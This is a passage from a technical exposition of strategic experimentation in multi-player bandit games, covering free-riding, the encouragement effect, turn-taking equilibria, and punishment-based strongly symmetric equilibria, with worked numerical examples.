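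Das and colleagues also show that the cutoff equilibrium has the highest total payoff whenever it exists. In it, the better experimenter does all the experimenting that is done alone, and the range of beliefs in which both players experiment is as wide as it can be. So sharing the burden equally is no longer always best. Swapping roles may still bring both players to the risky arm sooner, but it also replaces a fast learner with a slow one for a while. If the players are too similar for a cutoff equilibrium to exist, these effects work in opposite directions, and Das and colleagues could not establish which equilibrium is best overall.

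Their results also hold if the players differ only in how fast they learn, or only in how much a good arm pays them. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, get a similar result for players with different safe payoffs. A cutoff equilibrium exists if and only if the difference is large enough, and the player with the better safe option experiments less. They suggest this as a reason new technologies so often come from startups. An established firm gives up more by turning away from its existing business, so it can leave the experimenting to firms with less to lose.

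The obstacle to cutoffs disappears altogether under a different change to the model, in which each of two players has his own risky arm and both know that exactly one of the arms is good. Klein (2010), in *Learning and Experimentation in Strategic Bandit Problems*, analyses this case in a chapter written with Sven Rady. If one player experiments without success, he becomes more pessimistic about his own arm and his rival becomes more optimistic about the other. Similarly, evidence that helps one side in a lawsuit hurts the other. Two drug companies may also be in this position if one is working from the theory that a virus causes a disease and the other from the theory that a bacterium does.

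This game always has an equilibrium in which both players use cutoffs. As a player grows more confident in his own arm, his rival grows less confident and experiments less, if he changes at all. The player therefore has a stronger reason to experiment and can't expect more free information by waiting. With identical arms, by contrast, the players' prospects improve together, so the more optimistic a player is, the more he can rely on the other to experiment.

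The players' behaviour depends on the ratio of m1 to s. If it is below (2r + λ1)/(r + λ1), or 1.45 with the running example's rates, each acts as if he were alone, which is efficient. If it is above 2, each acts as if he cared only about current income. The running example's ratio is 2.5, so each player would use his risky arm whenever he gave it at least a 40% chance of being the good one. At 50% each, both would experiment until one succeeded, because simultaneous failures give no evidence about which arm is good and so leave the belief unchanged.

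Players still free-ride when the ratio is above 1.45, since at some beliefs both should experiment and only one does. But in every Markov perfect equilibrium, they are as likely to eventually learn which arm is good as they would be under the planner. They can't both be pessimistic at once, so if the stakes are high enough, at least one of them always has reason to continue.

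## How the prospect of others' experiments encourages one's own

When the arms are identical and one success proves them good, players stop experimenting at the same cutoff as a lone player unless they take endless turns. Other kinds of news can lead them to experiment past that cutoff. Suppose a research team is about to give up on a method that its rivals have already dropped. One more promising result would not settle whether the method works, but it might bring the rivals back, and the team could then learn from their results too. This encouragement effect makes another trial worth more to the team than it would be to a team with no rivals.

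Keller and Rady trace this encouragement to two conditions. A player's experiment must make the others more likely to experiment later, and their later experiments must still be worth something to him.

Conclusive news breaks the second condition. A pioneer who succeeds does bring his partner back to the risky arm, but he has nothing left to learn from him, which is why nobody in the symmetric equilibrium of the running example goes on longer than he would alone. (The second condition also fails in a version of the game with noisy income and no discounting.)

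### Noisy income

Both conditions hold in Bolton and Harris's game, where players learn from a noisy income and no single observation settles anything. The expected benefit of one player's experiment there is

b(p) = (ρ/2r)·p²(1 − p)²·u″(p), where ρ = (α1 − α0)²/σ².

The belief is as likely to tick up as down, so the slope of the value function drops out and only its curvature u″ matters. A player about to stop experimenting loses little if the belief ticks down, because he would just switch to the safe option. If it ticks up, the others experiment more, and he still has plenty to learn from them.

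Bolton and Harris found that the prospect of others' experiments works against free-riding, because a player who experiments now may lead the others to join in sooner. Free-riding is still the stronger effect in the symmetric equilibrium. The players become more pessimistic about the risky arm before they stop than a lone player would, but they still stop too early, and before stopping they divide their time between the risky and safe arms. Adding players strengthens both effects.

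In an example with five players, r = 1, s = 1, m1 = 1.5 and m0 = 0.3, the noise is set so that a lone player would stop at a belief of 0.455 (ρ is then about 0.55). The efficient cutoff is 0.315. In the symmetric equilibrium the players stop at 0.431, so encouragement closes about a sixth of the gap between the lone player's cutoff and the efficient one.

Bolton and Harris established the effect only for the symmetric equilibrium. In 2016, Hörner and Skrzypacz noted that nobody yet knew whether the Brownian game had any asymmetric Markov perfect equilibria.

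### Occasional successes that prove nothing

Keller and Rady proved that when a bad arm also pays lump sums, at least one player in every Markov perfect equilibrium experiments at some beliefs below the lone player's cutoff.

An example from Hörner and colleagues shows why. It has five players, with r = 1, s = 1, h = 1.5, λ1 = 1 and λ0 = 0.2, which gives the same average payoffs as in the noisy case. A lone player again stops at a belief of 0.455. At that belief, the risky arm pays him 0.154 less per unit of time than the safe arm and brings successes at a rate of 0.564. A success would raise his belief to 0.807 and his expected payoff from 1 to 1.273. The benefit is therefore 0.564 × 0.273 = 0.154, which equals the loss, so he is indifferent between the two arms.

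Now suppose all five players plan to stop at 0.455. If one of them tries the risky arm once more and succeeds, all five will use it at the new belief of 0.807, and each will learn five times as fast as a lone player. If they then follow the symmetric equilibrium, the payoff after a success rises to 1.290 and the benefit of the experiment to 0.164, which exceeds its cost. Someone will therefore want to continue, so stopping at 0.455 is not an equilibrium. Keller and Rady's proof uses a similar argument for any number of players and any Markov perfect equilibrium.

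But the players don't continue for long. In the symmetric equilibrium they stop when their belief falls to 0.450, though efficiency requires them to go on until it falls to 0.270. If they start from a belief of 0.5 and have no success, they do at most 0.253 units of experimenting in total, compared with the 0.226 a lone player would do and the 1.241 a planner would choose.

Encouragement is weak here because a success is strong evidence. At a belief of 0.807 the risky arm is already a good bet, and most of the pioneer's gain from his success is the higher payoff he could have had alone. The other four players add only 0.017 to a gain of 0.273. Even if they did exactly what a planner would want after a success, and everyone shared the result equally, a player would still stop experimenting at a belief of 0.443.

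The five players also experiment very slowly. At a belief of 0.5, each spends less than 3% of his time on the risky arm, so together they experiment at about a seventh of the rate of a lone player. A group that starts at that belief captures only 4% of the social value of shared information.

### Turns that leave everyone better off

Giving each player his own cutoff doesn't solve this. Keller and Rady show that, as with conclusive news, no Markov perfect equilibrium has all players using cutoffs.

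Players who take turns can keep up a higher intensity of experimentation than in the symmetric equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a player who shirks slows the fall in the belief, and because the others experiment more at higher beliefs, he gets extra help from them. When players take turns, a player who skips his turn only delays his partner's.

In Keller and Rady's construction for the five-player example, all five players use the risky arm full time until the belief falls to 0.567, then divide their time until it reaches 0.530. From there they experiment one at a time until they stop at 0.448. They experiment hardly any more in total than in the symmetric equilibrium, but seven times as fast at a belief of 0.5. A group that starts at 0.5 captures about a third of the social value, compared with 4% in the symmetric equilibrium.

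With conclusive news and a finite number of turns, the last player to experiment is worse off near the end than he would be in the symmetric equilibrium. With inconclusive news, players who take turns keep experimenting down to a lower belief than players in the symmetric equilibrium do, and their average payoff is higher at every belief above the one at which they stop. Keller and Rady prove that if the turns are short enough, each player's payoff is close enough to the average that everyone gains, including the last experimenter.

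The players could extend experimentation further by rewarding whoever experiments last. Keller and Rady give a two-player numerical example with r = 1, s = 1.5, h = 2, λ1 = 1.5 and λ0 = 0.5. They let the last experimenter free-ride for longer at middling beliefs, which raises his expected payoff after a success and makes him willing to continue at lower beliefs. But the other player then has less reason to join in when the outlook is better, so the range of beliefs at which only one of them experiments grows.

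Across the six equilibria that Keller and Rady computed, the beliefs at which the players join in moved, and the belief at which experimenting ends fell by only about a fifth as much. The average payoff rose at low beliefs and fell at high ones, so they conjecture that no Markov perfect equilibrium is best for every starting belief. In four of the six, both players still did better than in the symmetric equilibrium, but in the two most unequal ones, the player who was not the last to experiment did worse at some beliefs.

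In the most unequal of the six equilibria, the player who is not the last to experiment becomes more pessimistic about the arm as he experiments alone without success, yet his expected payoff rises. This happens because he is getting closer to the belief at which his partner takes over and he can free-ride. Keller and Rady call this an anticipation effect, and it also occurs in the equilibria with endless turns.

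### When the news is a breakdown

In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady reverse the game so that events are bad news. The old machine costs s per unit of time to run. The new one costs nothing except a lump sum h each time it breaks down. A bad machine breaks down at rate λ0, and a good one never does. One breakdown therefore proves that the new machine is bad, and the belief p that it is good rises until one occurs.

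The planner's problem is easier than before. If all N players use the new machine until the first breakdown and then go back to the old one, each expects a cost of

(1 − p)·[Nλ0/(r + Nλ0)]·(rh/N + s).

The first factor is the chance that the machine is bad. The second discounts for the wait until the first breakdown, and the third is a player's average share of that breakdown plus the cost of the old machine from then on. The players should try the new machine if this is less than s, which means at beliefs above

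pN* = 1 − (r + Nλ0)s / [λ0(rh + Ns)].

With Keller and Rady's numbers (r = 1, s = 2, h = 8, λ0 = 1), a player who ignores the future needs a belief of at least 0.75 to choose the risky option, a lone player who looks ahead needs 0.6, and an efficient pair needs 0.5.

Encouragement arises here even though a breakdown is conclusive, because a player who tries the machine for a while without a breakdown has found mildly good news, which is enough to meet both conditions. Suppose player 2 follows the lone player's rule and starts experimenting only when the belief reaches 0.6. Just below 0.6, player 1 wants to experiment, because a short period without a breakdown will get player 2 to start. Just above 0.6, player 1 would rather stop and let player 2 experiment. Hörner and Skrzypacz use this comparison to separate encouragement from free-riding. With conclusive good news, only free-riding remains,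 because a player who experiments below the others' cutoff without success pushes the belief further below it.

In the symmetric equilibrium of the two-player example, players begin experimenting at a belief of 0.544. Each spends 29% of his time on the new machine at 0.6 and all of it from 0.667 upwards. Above 0.667, every Markov perfect equilibrium matches the planner's solution. Free-riding is therefore harmful at the start, when players who begin at 0.53 never try a machine that they should try. Players who do start experimenting do more of it as their confidence grows, whereas in the good-news case they do less as their confidence fades.

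If the players take turns instead, they begin using the new machine at a belief of 0.517. Turn-taking does better from low starting beliefs, where players in the symmetric equilibrium experiment little or not at all. Just below 0.667, the symmetric equilibrium does better, because both players use the new machine nearly full time while the turn-takers still use it one at a time. With conclusive good news, by contrast, turn-taking always gives the higher average payoff.

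Free-riding can also leave a player worse off than the one who experiments. In the most unequal of these equilibria, player 1 tries the new machine alone until the belief reaches 0.564, player 2 then tries it alone until 0.667, and after that both use it. Player 2 learns from player 1's trials when experimenting costs most, but at 0.564 he expects a cost of 2.00, the same as if he used only the old machine, while player 1 expects 1.64. Player 1's trials can help player 2 only by raising the belief to 0.564, where player 2 has to start experimenting himself and is no better off than with the old machine.

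Information can even make players worse off. In the symmetric equilibrium, players with beliefs between 0.544 and 0.667 would turn down a free test result that moved their belief slightly up or down. The result would help each player make better choices, but it would also change how much the other player experiments, and on average the loss from that change exceeds the gain from better choices.

### How much of the gap encouragement closes

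| News | Players | Lone player's cutoff | Symmetric equilibrium | Efficient cutoff | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive success (running example) | 2 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.164 | 0% |
| Inconclusive successes | 5 | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.270 | 3% |
| Noisy income | 5 | 0.455 | 0.431 | 0.315 | 17% |
| Conclusive breakdown | 2 | 0.600 | 0.544 | 0.500 | 56% |

The cases differ in more than the kind of news, so the last column is only a rough guide, but its order makes sense. Encouragement is strongest when good news comes in small steps, because a small step can bring the others back to experimenting while there is still most of the learning to do. A big success also brings them back, but by then the pioneer needs their experiments much less.

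Encouragement doesn't remove the temptation to let someone else experiment first, even where it moves the cutoff a long way. In these equilibria, shirking hurts a player only through its effect on the belief. If the others could respond to the shirking itself, the five players with inconclusive successes could keep experimenting at full intensity down to a belief of about 0.399.

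## Punishing a player who stops experimenting

Suppose the five players in the example with inconclusive successes have had no successes, and their belief has fallen to 0.42. A lone player would have stopped at 0.455, while a planner would have all five continue down to 0.270. Suppose also that each player knows the other four will stop for good as soon as he does.

If player 2 now switches to the safe arm, the others will soon leave him to experiment alone, and a lone player with a belief of 0.42 plays safe. So if he stops, everyone stops, and he is choosing between five experiments and none. The five experiments bring him a benefit of 5b(p), and he gives up only c(p) because he carries out just one of them. A planner also compares 5b(p) with c(p), whereas a player in a Markov perfect equilibrium compares only b(p) with c(p).

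Hörner and colleagues build their equilibria on this idea. The threat to stop is credible at a belief of 0.42, because nobody wants to experiment alone there, but it isn't credible above 0.455. That is why the simple rule "play safe for good if someone has shirked" failed in the running example. The players can't avoid those higher beliefs, because the other four are still experimenting when player 2 stops, and if one of them succeeds the belief jumps to about 0.78. The players therefore need a punishment they are willing to carry out when the risky arm looks good.

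### The game with a decision interval

Each player chooses an arm at times 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on. Payoffs arrive continuously in between, but nobody can act on them until the interval ends. With the discount factor δ = exp(−rΔ), an interval on the safe arm adds (1 − δ)s to a player's payoff, and an interval on the risky arm adds (1 − δ)m(p) in expectation.

At each decision, all the players also see a new random number that is unrelated to the quality of the arm, such as a published lottery result. They use it to agree on when a punishment ends.

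In the five-player example with Δ = 0.01, δ is about 0.99. If all five players experiment for one interval without success, the odds that the arm is good fall by about 4%.

### Two states and the moves between them

The whole plan consists of two states, each with its own cutoff.

- In the *normal state*, everyone uses the risky arm if the belief is above a low cutoff pL, and the safe arm otherwise. If one player breaks this rule, the next interval begins in the punishment state. Otherwise the normal state continues.
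- In the *punishment state*, everyone uses the risky arm only if the belief is above a high cutoff pH. If one player breaks this rule, the punishment state continues. Otherwise the random number returns play to the normal state with probability η(p), which depends on the belief.

The example uses a low cutoff pL = 0.42 and a high cutoff pH = 0.95. The high cutoff is well above the myopic cutoff of 0.583, so in the punishment state players turn down the risky arm even at beliefs where its expected immediate payoff is higher than the safe arm's. Below pL and above pH, players take the same action in both states.

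The plan is strongly symmetric, so the players who didn't deviate stop experimenting too. The punishment is the same whatever the offence, and breaking the punishment rule only prolongs it. Uniform punishment comes from Abreu (1988). *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* describes strategies by an intended path of play and a punishment path for each player. Ray (2006) explains in *Repeated Games* that in a discounted repeated game the punishment doesn't need to vary with the deviation, because if a player's worst equilibrium doesn't deter him, no milder punishment will.

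### The incentive constraint

Let W(p) be a player's expected payoff in the normal state and w(p) his expected payoff in the punishment state. Let E_K[W] be the expectation of W over the beliefs that might result one interval later if K players use the risky arm in the meantime.

In the normal state above pL, a player is willing to use the risky arm if

(1 − δ)m(p) + δ·E_N[W] ≥ (1 − δ)s + δ·E_{N−1}[w].

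The left side is what he gets by following the rule. He earns the risky arm's expected payoff for one interval, N players produce evidence, and play stays in the normal state. The right side is what he gets by shirking. He earns the safe payoff for one interval, only N − 1 players produce evidence, and play moves to the punishment state. Rearranged, the condition is

δ·{E_N[W] − E_{N−1}[w]} ≥ (1 − δ)c(p),

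so the future payoff he loses must be at least the current payoff he saves.

At a belief of 0.44, which is below the lone player's cutoff, a player who plays safe for one interval saves 0.0017 and loses evidence worth only 0.0013 to him. Without punishment, he would therefore shirk. Moving to the punishment state lowers his payoff by another 0.0113, mostly because the others then stop experimenting, so his total loss is 0.0126, which is more than seven times what he saves.

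The constraint is harder to satisfy at some beliefs than at others. Above pH, the risky arm has the higher immediate payoff, so nobody needs an incentive to use it. At beliefs between the cutoffs and well away from pL, the gain from shirking for one interval shrinks with Δ, but the difference between W and w doesn't. At a belief of 0.5, for example, the gain is 0.001 and the difference is more than 0.04. Shirking therefore can't be profitable at these beliefs if the intervals are short enough.

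Shirking is hardest to deter when the belief is just above pL. One more interval without a success takes the belief below pL, and then everyone plays safe whether or not anyone has shirked. A player who shirks there can therefore be punished only if one of the others succeeds. With pL = 0.42, the constraint still holds at these beliefs, but by only about 0.0002. How far the players can lower pL depends on how much a success raises the belief.

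### Why the players carry out the punishment

The punishment also has to be in each player's interest. At beliefs below 0.455, players need no further incentive to carry it out, because nobody gains by experimenting alone. They can set η(p) to zero and play safe forever.

At higher beliefs, a player would rather use the risky arm even if no one else does. He is willing to play safe during the punishment because doing so gives him a chance of returning to the normal state, where five players experiment. If he uses the risky arm instead, he loses that chance for the current interval. Cartels rely on the same incentive. A firm loses money by taking part in a price war, but refusing would prolong the war and delay the reward for ending it, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes on repeated games.

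A punishment that ended too readily would hardly deter anyone, so the probability of returning has to be just high enough. To find it, begin with the best a player could do if the others followed the punishment rule for ever:

w(p) = the larger of (1 − δ)s + δw(p) and (1 − δ)m(p) + δ·E_1[w], for beliefs up to pH.

The terms are his payoffs from the safe arm, which leaves the belief where it is, and from experimenting alone. Hörner and colleagues choose η(p) so that a player who obeys the punishment rule gets exactly this w(p) too. He earns s for one interval, and then moves to the normal state with probability η(p):

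w(p) = (1 − δ)s + δ·{η(p)W(p) + [1 − η(p)]w(p)}.

Solving for the probability gives

η(p) = [(1 − δ)/δ]·[w(p) − s] / [W(p) − w(p)].

The numerator w(p) − s is what a player gives up by playing safe instead of experimenting alone. The denominator is his gain when the punishment ends. In the example, η(p) is about 0.2% per interval at a belief of 0.5 and 30% at a belief of 0.9. It rises with the belief because the risky arm becomes more attractive and the group's help in learning about it becomes less valuable.

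η(p) is a probability, so it can't exceed one. At a belief of 0.96, even a certain return to the normal state would not make up for one interval on the safe arm, so in the example everyone uses the risky arm above 0.95. With shorter intervals, the players would lose less before each random draw, and pH could be closer to one.

The calculation is simpler in continuous time. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2014), in *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games*, describe a version in which the players being punished use the safe arm at every belief short of certainty. The punishment then ends at a random moment, and at beliefs above the lone player's cutoff it does so at the rate

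r·[V1*(p) − s] / [W(p) − V1*(p)],

where V1*(p) is the lone player's payoff.

### One deviation from start to finish

Suppose the players start from a belief of 0.5 and have no success in the first six intervals. Player 2 then shirks for one interval.

| Interval | State | Belief at the start | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Normal | 0.500, falling to 0.440 by the end | All five use the risky arm |
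| 7 | Normal | 0.440 | Player 2 plays safe, the other four use the risky arm |
| 8, if nobody succeeded in 7 (98%) | Punishment | 0.432 | All play safe, and never experiment again |
| 8, if one of the four succeeded in 7 (2%) | Punishment | 0.792 | All play safe, with an 8% chance of returning to normal after each interval |
| After a return to normal | Normal | 0.792 | All five use the risky arm |

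If player 2 had not shirked and still nobody had succeeded, the group would have experimented for two more intervals after the seventh and stopped at a belief of 0.411. His shirking almost always makes the group stop earlier. Each player then earns 1 per unit of time from the safe arm, and the belief stays at 0.432 permanently. Player 3 would lose by trying the risky arm once more, because he would be experimenting alone at a belief below 0.455.

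If one of the four succeeds, the players' belief is 0.792, and they have to turn down a risky arm that pays 1.25 on average. Suppose player 3 uses it anyway for one interval. His expected payoff immediately rises by 0.0025, and the value of what he might learn brings his total gain to 0.0026. If he plays safe, he has an 8% chance of moving from the punishment state, worth 1.257 to him, to the normal state, worth 1.290. That chance is also worth 0.0026, so he is willing to play safe.

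The punishment lasts about 13 intervals on average, during which nobody learns anything. Each of the five players loses 0.033, including the one whose success raised the belief. In equilibrium, though, this loss never occurs. Everyone can see that they wouldn't gain by shirking, so nobody shirks and the plan stays in the normal state.

### How severe a punishment can be

No plan can keep a player's payoff below V1*(p), since he can always act as if he were alone. (With a fixed interval Δ, the exact limit is the payoff of a lone player who can change arms only every Δ, which approaches V1*(p) as Δ shrinks.) The two-state plan can bring the payoff of a player in the punishment state arbitrarily close to V1*(p), because the others' experiments lose their value to him as pH rises towards one.

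In repeated games, the corresponding floor is what Ray calls a player's security level, the most he can guarantee himself whatever the others do. The simplest punishment in those games is to return permanently to the equilibrium of the one-shot game, which may leave a player well above this level. Similarly, players here could respond to a deviation by returning to the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. This would be credible, but milder than reducing the deviator to the payoff he would get alone. At a belief of 0.807, for example, a player's expected payoff is 1.303 in the normal state, 1.290 in the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium and 1.273 alone, so reverting to Markov play would inflict less than half of the largest possible loss.

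### Why punishing everyone loses nothing

In some repeated games, it is wasteful to punish four innocent players for what the fifth did. Ray gives an example, taken from Abreu, of two firms that each choose a low, medium or high output. Each earns 10 if both keep output low, and a firm that cheats by producing a medium amount earns 15. The only equilibrium of the one-shot game gives each firm 7.

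If the firms respond to cheating by playing that equilibrium forever, they can sustain low output when the discount factor is at least 5/8. A harsher symmetric punishment, in which both firms flood the market once, at a cost of 15 each, and then return to low output, works down to 3/5. A punishment aimed only at the cheat, which lets the other firm profit from it, works down to 4/7. So in this market, firms that use only symmetric punishments can't cooperate at some discount factors where other firms can.

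In the experimentation game, Hörner and colleagues prove that strongly symmetric equilibria achieve both the highest and the lowest average payoff of any perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in the limit as Δ shrinks. The result for the lowest payoff holds because a symmetric punishment already brings every player down to the floor, V1*(p), and a punishment aimed at one player can't take him lower.

The result for the highest payoff is more surprising, because it might be easier to reward one experimenter than five. Consider the last interval before the players give up, and suppose that L of the N players experiment in it. A success would raise the belief from p to j, where the players' average payoff is at most W(j). Each of the N − L bystanders must then get at least V1*(j), so the L experimenters can share at most

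N·W(j) − (N − L)·V1*(j).

If one of the L shirks, another may still succeed, and the shirker will then get at least V1*(j). When successes are the only source of news, averaging the incentive constraint over the L experimenters and collecting terms gives

λ(p)·[N·W(j) − (N − 1)·V1*(j) − s] ≥ r·c(p),

where λ(p) = pλ1 + (1 − p)λ0 is the expected rate of successes for one player. L has dropped out. With fewer experimenters, each can expect a larger reward after a success, but a success is less likely, and the two effects cancel exactly. The players can therefore keep experimenting down to the same belief whether one of them does it or all of them do, and they learn fastest if all of them do.

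The result concerns only the players' average payoff. An unequal equilibrium might give player 1 more than any symmetric one does, and Hörner and colleagues leave open how much he could get. They also don't expect the result to hold in every symmetric game of this kind, and strongly symmetric equilibria make no sense if the players differ.

### Solving for the best and worst payoffs together

The best and worst equilibrium payoffs depend on each other. A harsher punishment lets the players sustain more experimentation, and more experimentation in the normal state increases the reward for enduring a punishment.

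Abreu (1986), in *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames*, found this pattern in repeated games between identical firms, where the best symmetric punishment consists of a stick and a carrot. In a passage that yyasuda (2010) quotes in *A note on Abreu (1986)*, Abreu points out that the carrot is the most collusive outcome the punishment can support, so solving for the punishment also gives the greatest possible collusion. In Ray's example with a discount factor of 3/5, the best payoff is 10 and the symmetric punishment is worth −15 × 2/5 + 10 × 3/5 = 0. The punishment's value therefore depends on the best payoff, which the firms sustain through the threat of that same punishment.

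*Strongly Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Infinitely Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Cronshaw and Luenberger, 1994) gave a more general treatment for repeated games. The best and worst payoffs in those games are fixed numbers, because every period offers the players the same choices. In the experimentation game the belief changes, so the best and worst payoffs are functions of the belief. Hörner and colleagues find these functions from a pair of linked equations.

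Now let W(p) and w(p) be the best and worst payoffs over all strongly symmetric equilibria in which players don't randomise individually. Let κ be the action that the plan asks of everyone, 1 for risky and 0 for safe, and let k be the action that one player actually takes. The equations are

W(p) = max over κ of {(1 − δ)[(1 − κ)s + κm(p)] + δ·E_{Nκ}[W]},

w(p) = min over κ of max over k of {(1 − δ)[(1 − k)s + km(p)] + δ·E_{(N−1)κ+k}[w]}.

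In both equations, κ must be an action the players can sustain at belief p. This means that a player who takes κ and expects W afterwards does at least as well as one who makes his best deviation and expects w afterwards.

Each equation looks like an ordinary Bellman equation. The equation for W describes a planner who may choose only sustainable actions. In the equation for w, the other players choose the sustainable action that hurts a player most, he responds as best he can, and the punishment starts again. The equations must be solved together because W and w jointly determine which actions are sustainable. For a given Δ, Hörner and colleagues solve them by computer, starting with the planner's payoff for W and the lone player's payoff for w and applying the equations repeatedly until the values converge. They have no proof that this always works, but it did so reliably when Δ was small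 enough.

As Δ shrinks, the equations become

W(p) = s + max over κ of κ·[N·b(p, W) − c(p)],

w(p) = s + min over κ of (N − 1)κ·b(p, w) + max over k of k·[b(p, w) − c(p)],

where b(p, W) and b(p, w) are the expected benefit of one experiment, calculated with W or w as the value of what follows. There is a belief p̂ at or below which only the safe arm is sustainable. Between p̂ and 1, the players can sustain either arm. This holds for every kind of news in Hörner and colleagues' model except conclusive successes on their own, which need a different construction but lead to the same kind of limit.

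The solution for w is the lone player's payoff V1*(p). Other players' experiments can only help, so the harshest choice is κ = 0, and what is left is the lone player's Bellman equation. The solution for W is the payoff when all N players use the risky arm above p̂ and the safe arm below it. For beliefs above p̂, this is

W(p) = m(p) + c(p̂)·u(p)/u(p̂), with u(p) = (1 − p)·[(1 − p)/p]^μ,

where μ is the number that determines the planner's cutoff for N players.

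In the five-player example, p̂ is 0.399, the belief at which the condition for the last interval holds with equality. From a starting belief of 0.5, each player's expected payoff is 1.059 in the best equilibrium, compared with 1.008 alone and 1.080 under a planner. The group captures 70% of the social value of shared information, but only about a third when the players take turns under Markov strategies.

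## Why the kind of news limits what punishment can achieve

In the five-player example, the threat to stop keeps the group experimenting down to a belief of 0.399. Experimentation stops at 0.450 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium, while a planner would continue to 0.270. Shorter decision intervals wouldn't close the remaining gap, because 0.399 is already the limit as the interval Δ shrinks to zero. With a different kind of news, the same threat could get the players to the efficient cutoff or fail to move the cutoff at all.

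Hörner and colleagues cover these possibilities in one theorem. As Δ shrinks, the highest average payoff in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium approaches what the players would get if all N used the risky arm above some belief p̂ and the safe arm otherwise. This attainable cutoff is never below the efficient cutoff pN* or above the lone player's cutoff p1*. Its exact position depends on the news:

- If the noisy income reveals anything about the arm's quality (ρ > 0), then p̂ = pN* and the players can do as well as a planner. This holds whether or not lump sums are informative too.
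- If the players learn only from lump sums, and a bad arm sometimes pays them as well, p̂ is below p1*. It equals pN* only if a single success is weak enough evidence.
- If the players learn only from lump sums and a bad arm never pays them, p̂ = p1*.

A player has the same incentives as a planner if all experimenting ends when he shirks. Just above pN*, whether it ends depends on what the others find before they can respond to the shirking. If a success in that time would lead the shirker to experiment alone, he can still profit from the others' results, so the threat to stop experimenting is weaker.

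### Noisy income

In the noisy-income example from Bolton and Harris's game, five players should stop at a belief of 0.315, and a lone player stops at 0.455. Suppose the five plan to stop at 0.35, slightly too early. Each player's expected payoff is then 1 at any belief up to 0.35. Above 0.35 it rises, at first by 0.165 per unit of belief, so its graph has a kink at 0.35. The planner's curve has no kink at its cutoff of 0.315, because of smooth pasting.

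The kink also deters shirking. If the belief is just above 0.35 and all five experiment for one more interval, the belief is about as likely to rise as to fall. They lose almost nothing if it falls, because they stop and get 1, and they gain if it rises, because they move onto the sloping part of the curve.

The belief's typical move is proportional to √Δ, because random ups and downs partly cancel. In this example, the expected gain from one more interval is about 0.025√Δ. A player who shirks saves the opportunity cost of one interval, about 0.28Δ, but loses this gain, because the belief is still far below 0.455 and everyone stops for good.

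A shirker loses about three times what he saves when Δ = 0.001, and about 28 times what he saves when Δ = 0.00001. Making the interval 100 times shorter divides the saving by 100 but the loss by only about 10, so nobody shirks when the intervals are short enough.

Hörner and colleagues prove this with a more cautious estimate, in which experimenting for one more interval is worth at least s plus a constant times Δ^(3/4), while a shirker can expect at most s plus a constant times Δ. Since Δ^(3/4) shrinks more slowly than Δ, the loss from shirking exceeds the saving when Δ is small enough.

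The same argument works for any planned cutoff above 0.315, because the payoff curve has a kink at every such cutoff. At 0.315 the kink disappears, and a shirker would lose only about half of what he saves. The players can therefore get as close to the efficient cutoff as they like, but getting closer requires shorter intervals.

The theorem requires only that the noisy income contain some information. Suppose we add a faint signal (ρ = 0.01) to the five-player example with inconclusive successes and keep the average payoffs the same. The signal is about one fiftieth as informative as the income in the noisy example. It barely changes what a planner would do, moving the efficient cutoff from 0.270 to 0.269, but it lowers the attainable cutoff from 0.399 to 0.269.

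This jump happens because the theorem lets Δ go to zero while the strength of the signal stays fixed. Over a short enough interval, even faint noise moves the belief by more than the steady decline between successes does. With intervals of realistic length, a signal this weak would make little difference, so the result doesn't mean that a trace of noise would make a real group efficient.

### Successes that a bad arm can also produce

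When players learn only from lump sums, the payoff curve still has a kink at a cutoff above pN*, but the belief declines until a success arrives and then jumps, instead of moving up in small steps. The chance of a success during an interval and the cost a shirker saves are both proportional to Δ, so shortening the interval can't change whether shirking is worthwhile.

At the attainable cutoff, what a shirker loses equals what he saves. The condition for the last interval from the previous section then holds with equality:

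Nλ(p̂)·[W(j) − s] − (N − 1)λ(p̂)·[V1*(j) − s] = r·c(p̂).

Here j is the belief after a success, and W is a player's expected payoff when all N players stop at p̂. The first term is a player's expected gain from successes if he does his share, and the second is his expected gain from the others' successes if he shirks and they punish him. Hörner and colleagues show that the equation has a single solution between pN* and p1*. The saving is larger than the loss below this solution and smaller above it.

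In the five-player example with λ1 = 1 and λ0 = 0.2, the solution is a belief of 0.399. At that belief, experimenting costs a player 0.221 per unit of time. A success would raise his payoff by 0.270 if nobody had shirked and by 0.231 if he were being punished. His own chance of a success is worth 0.140 to him, and the threat of punishment provides the other 0.081, because if he shirked he would lose 0.039 each time one of the other four succeeded. One player's experiment is worth 0.70 to the group, more than three times its cost, but the threat gives the player only part of that benefit.

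At a belief of 0.450, where experimentation has just stopped in the symmetric Markov equilibrium, the best equilibrium captures 52.5% of the social value of shared information, while the symmetric one captures none.

### How strong one success can be

The efficient cutoff satisfies a simpler equation, Nλ(pN*)·[W(j) − s] = r·c(pN*). It matches the equation for p̂ only if the term with V1* is zero, which requires that a lone player get no more than s after a success. So the players can achieve efficiency exactly when one success at pN* leaves the belief at or below p1*. In that case, a shirker who sees someone else succeed still doesn't want to experiment alone, and the others can stop for good despite the success.

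We can turn this into a condition on the two success rates. A success multiplies the odds by λ1/λ0. From the general formula for the planner's cutoff, the odds at pN* are

μN(s − m0) / [(μN + 1)(m1 − s)],

where μN is the value of μ for N players, which depends on r/N and on the two success rates. The odds at p1* are the same expression with μ1 in place of μN. Dividing one by the other removes the payoffs, so efficiency is possible if and only if

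λ1/λ0 ≤ μ1(μN + 1) / [(μ1 + 1)μN].

The table applies this to two cases with five players, r = 1 and s = 1. In both, a good arm pays 1.5 on average and a bad one 0.3. In the second case, successes are frequent but pay only 0.6 each, and using the risky arm costs 4.5 per unit of time.

| | λ1 = 1, λ0 = 0.2 | λ1 = 10, λ0 = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| μ1 and μ5 | 1.477 and 0.360 | 1.857 and 0.606 |
| Highest λ1/λ0 that allows efficiency | 2.25 | 1.72 |
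| Actual λ1/λ0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Efficient cutoff | 0.270 | 0.346 |
| Belief after one success there | 0.649 | 0.398 |
| Lone player's cutoff | 0.455 | 0.476 |
| Attainable cutoff | 0.399 | 0.346 |

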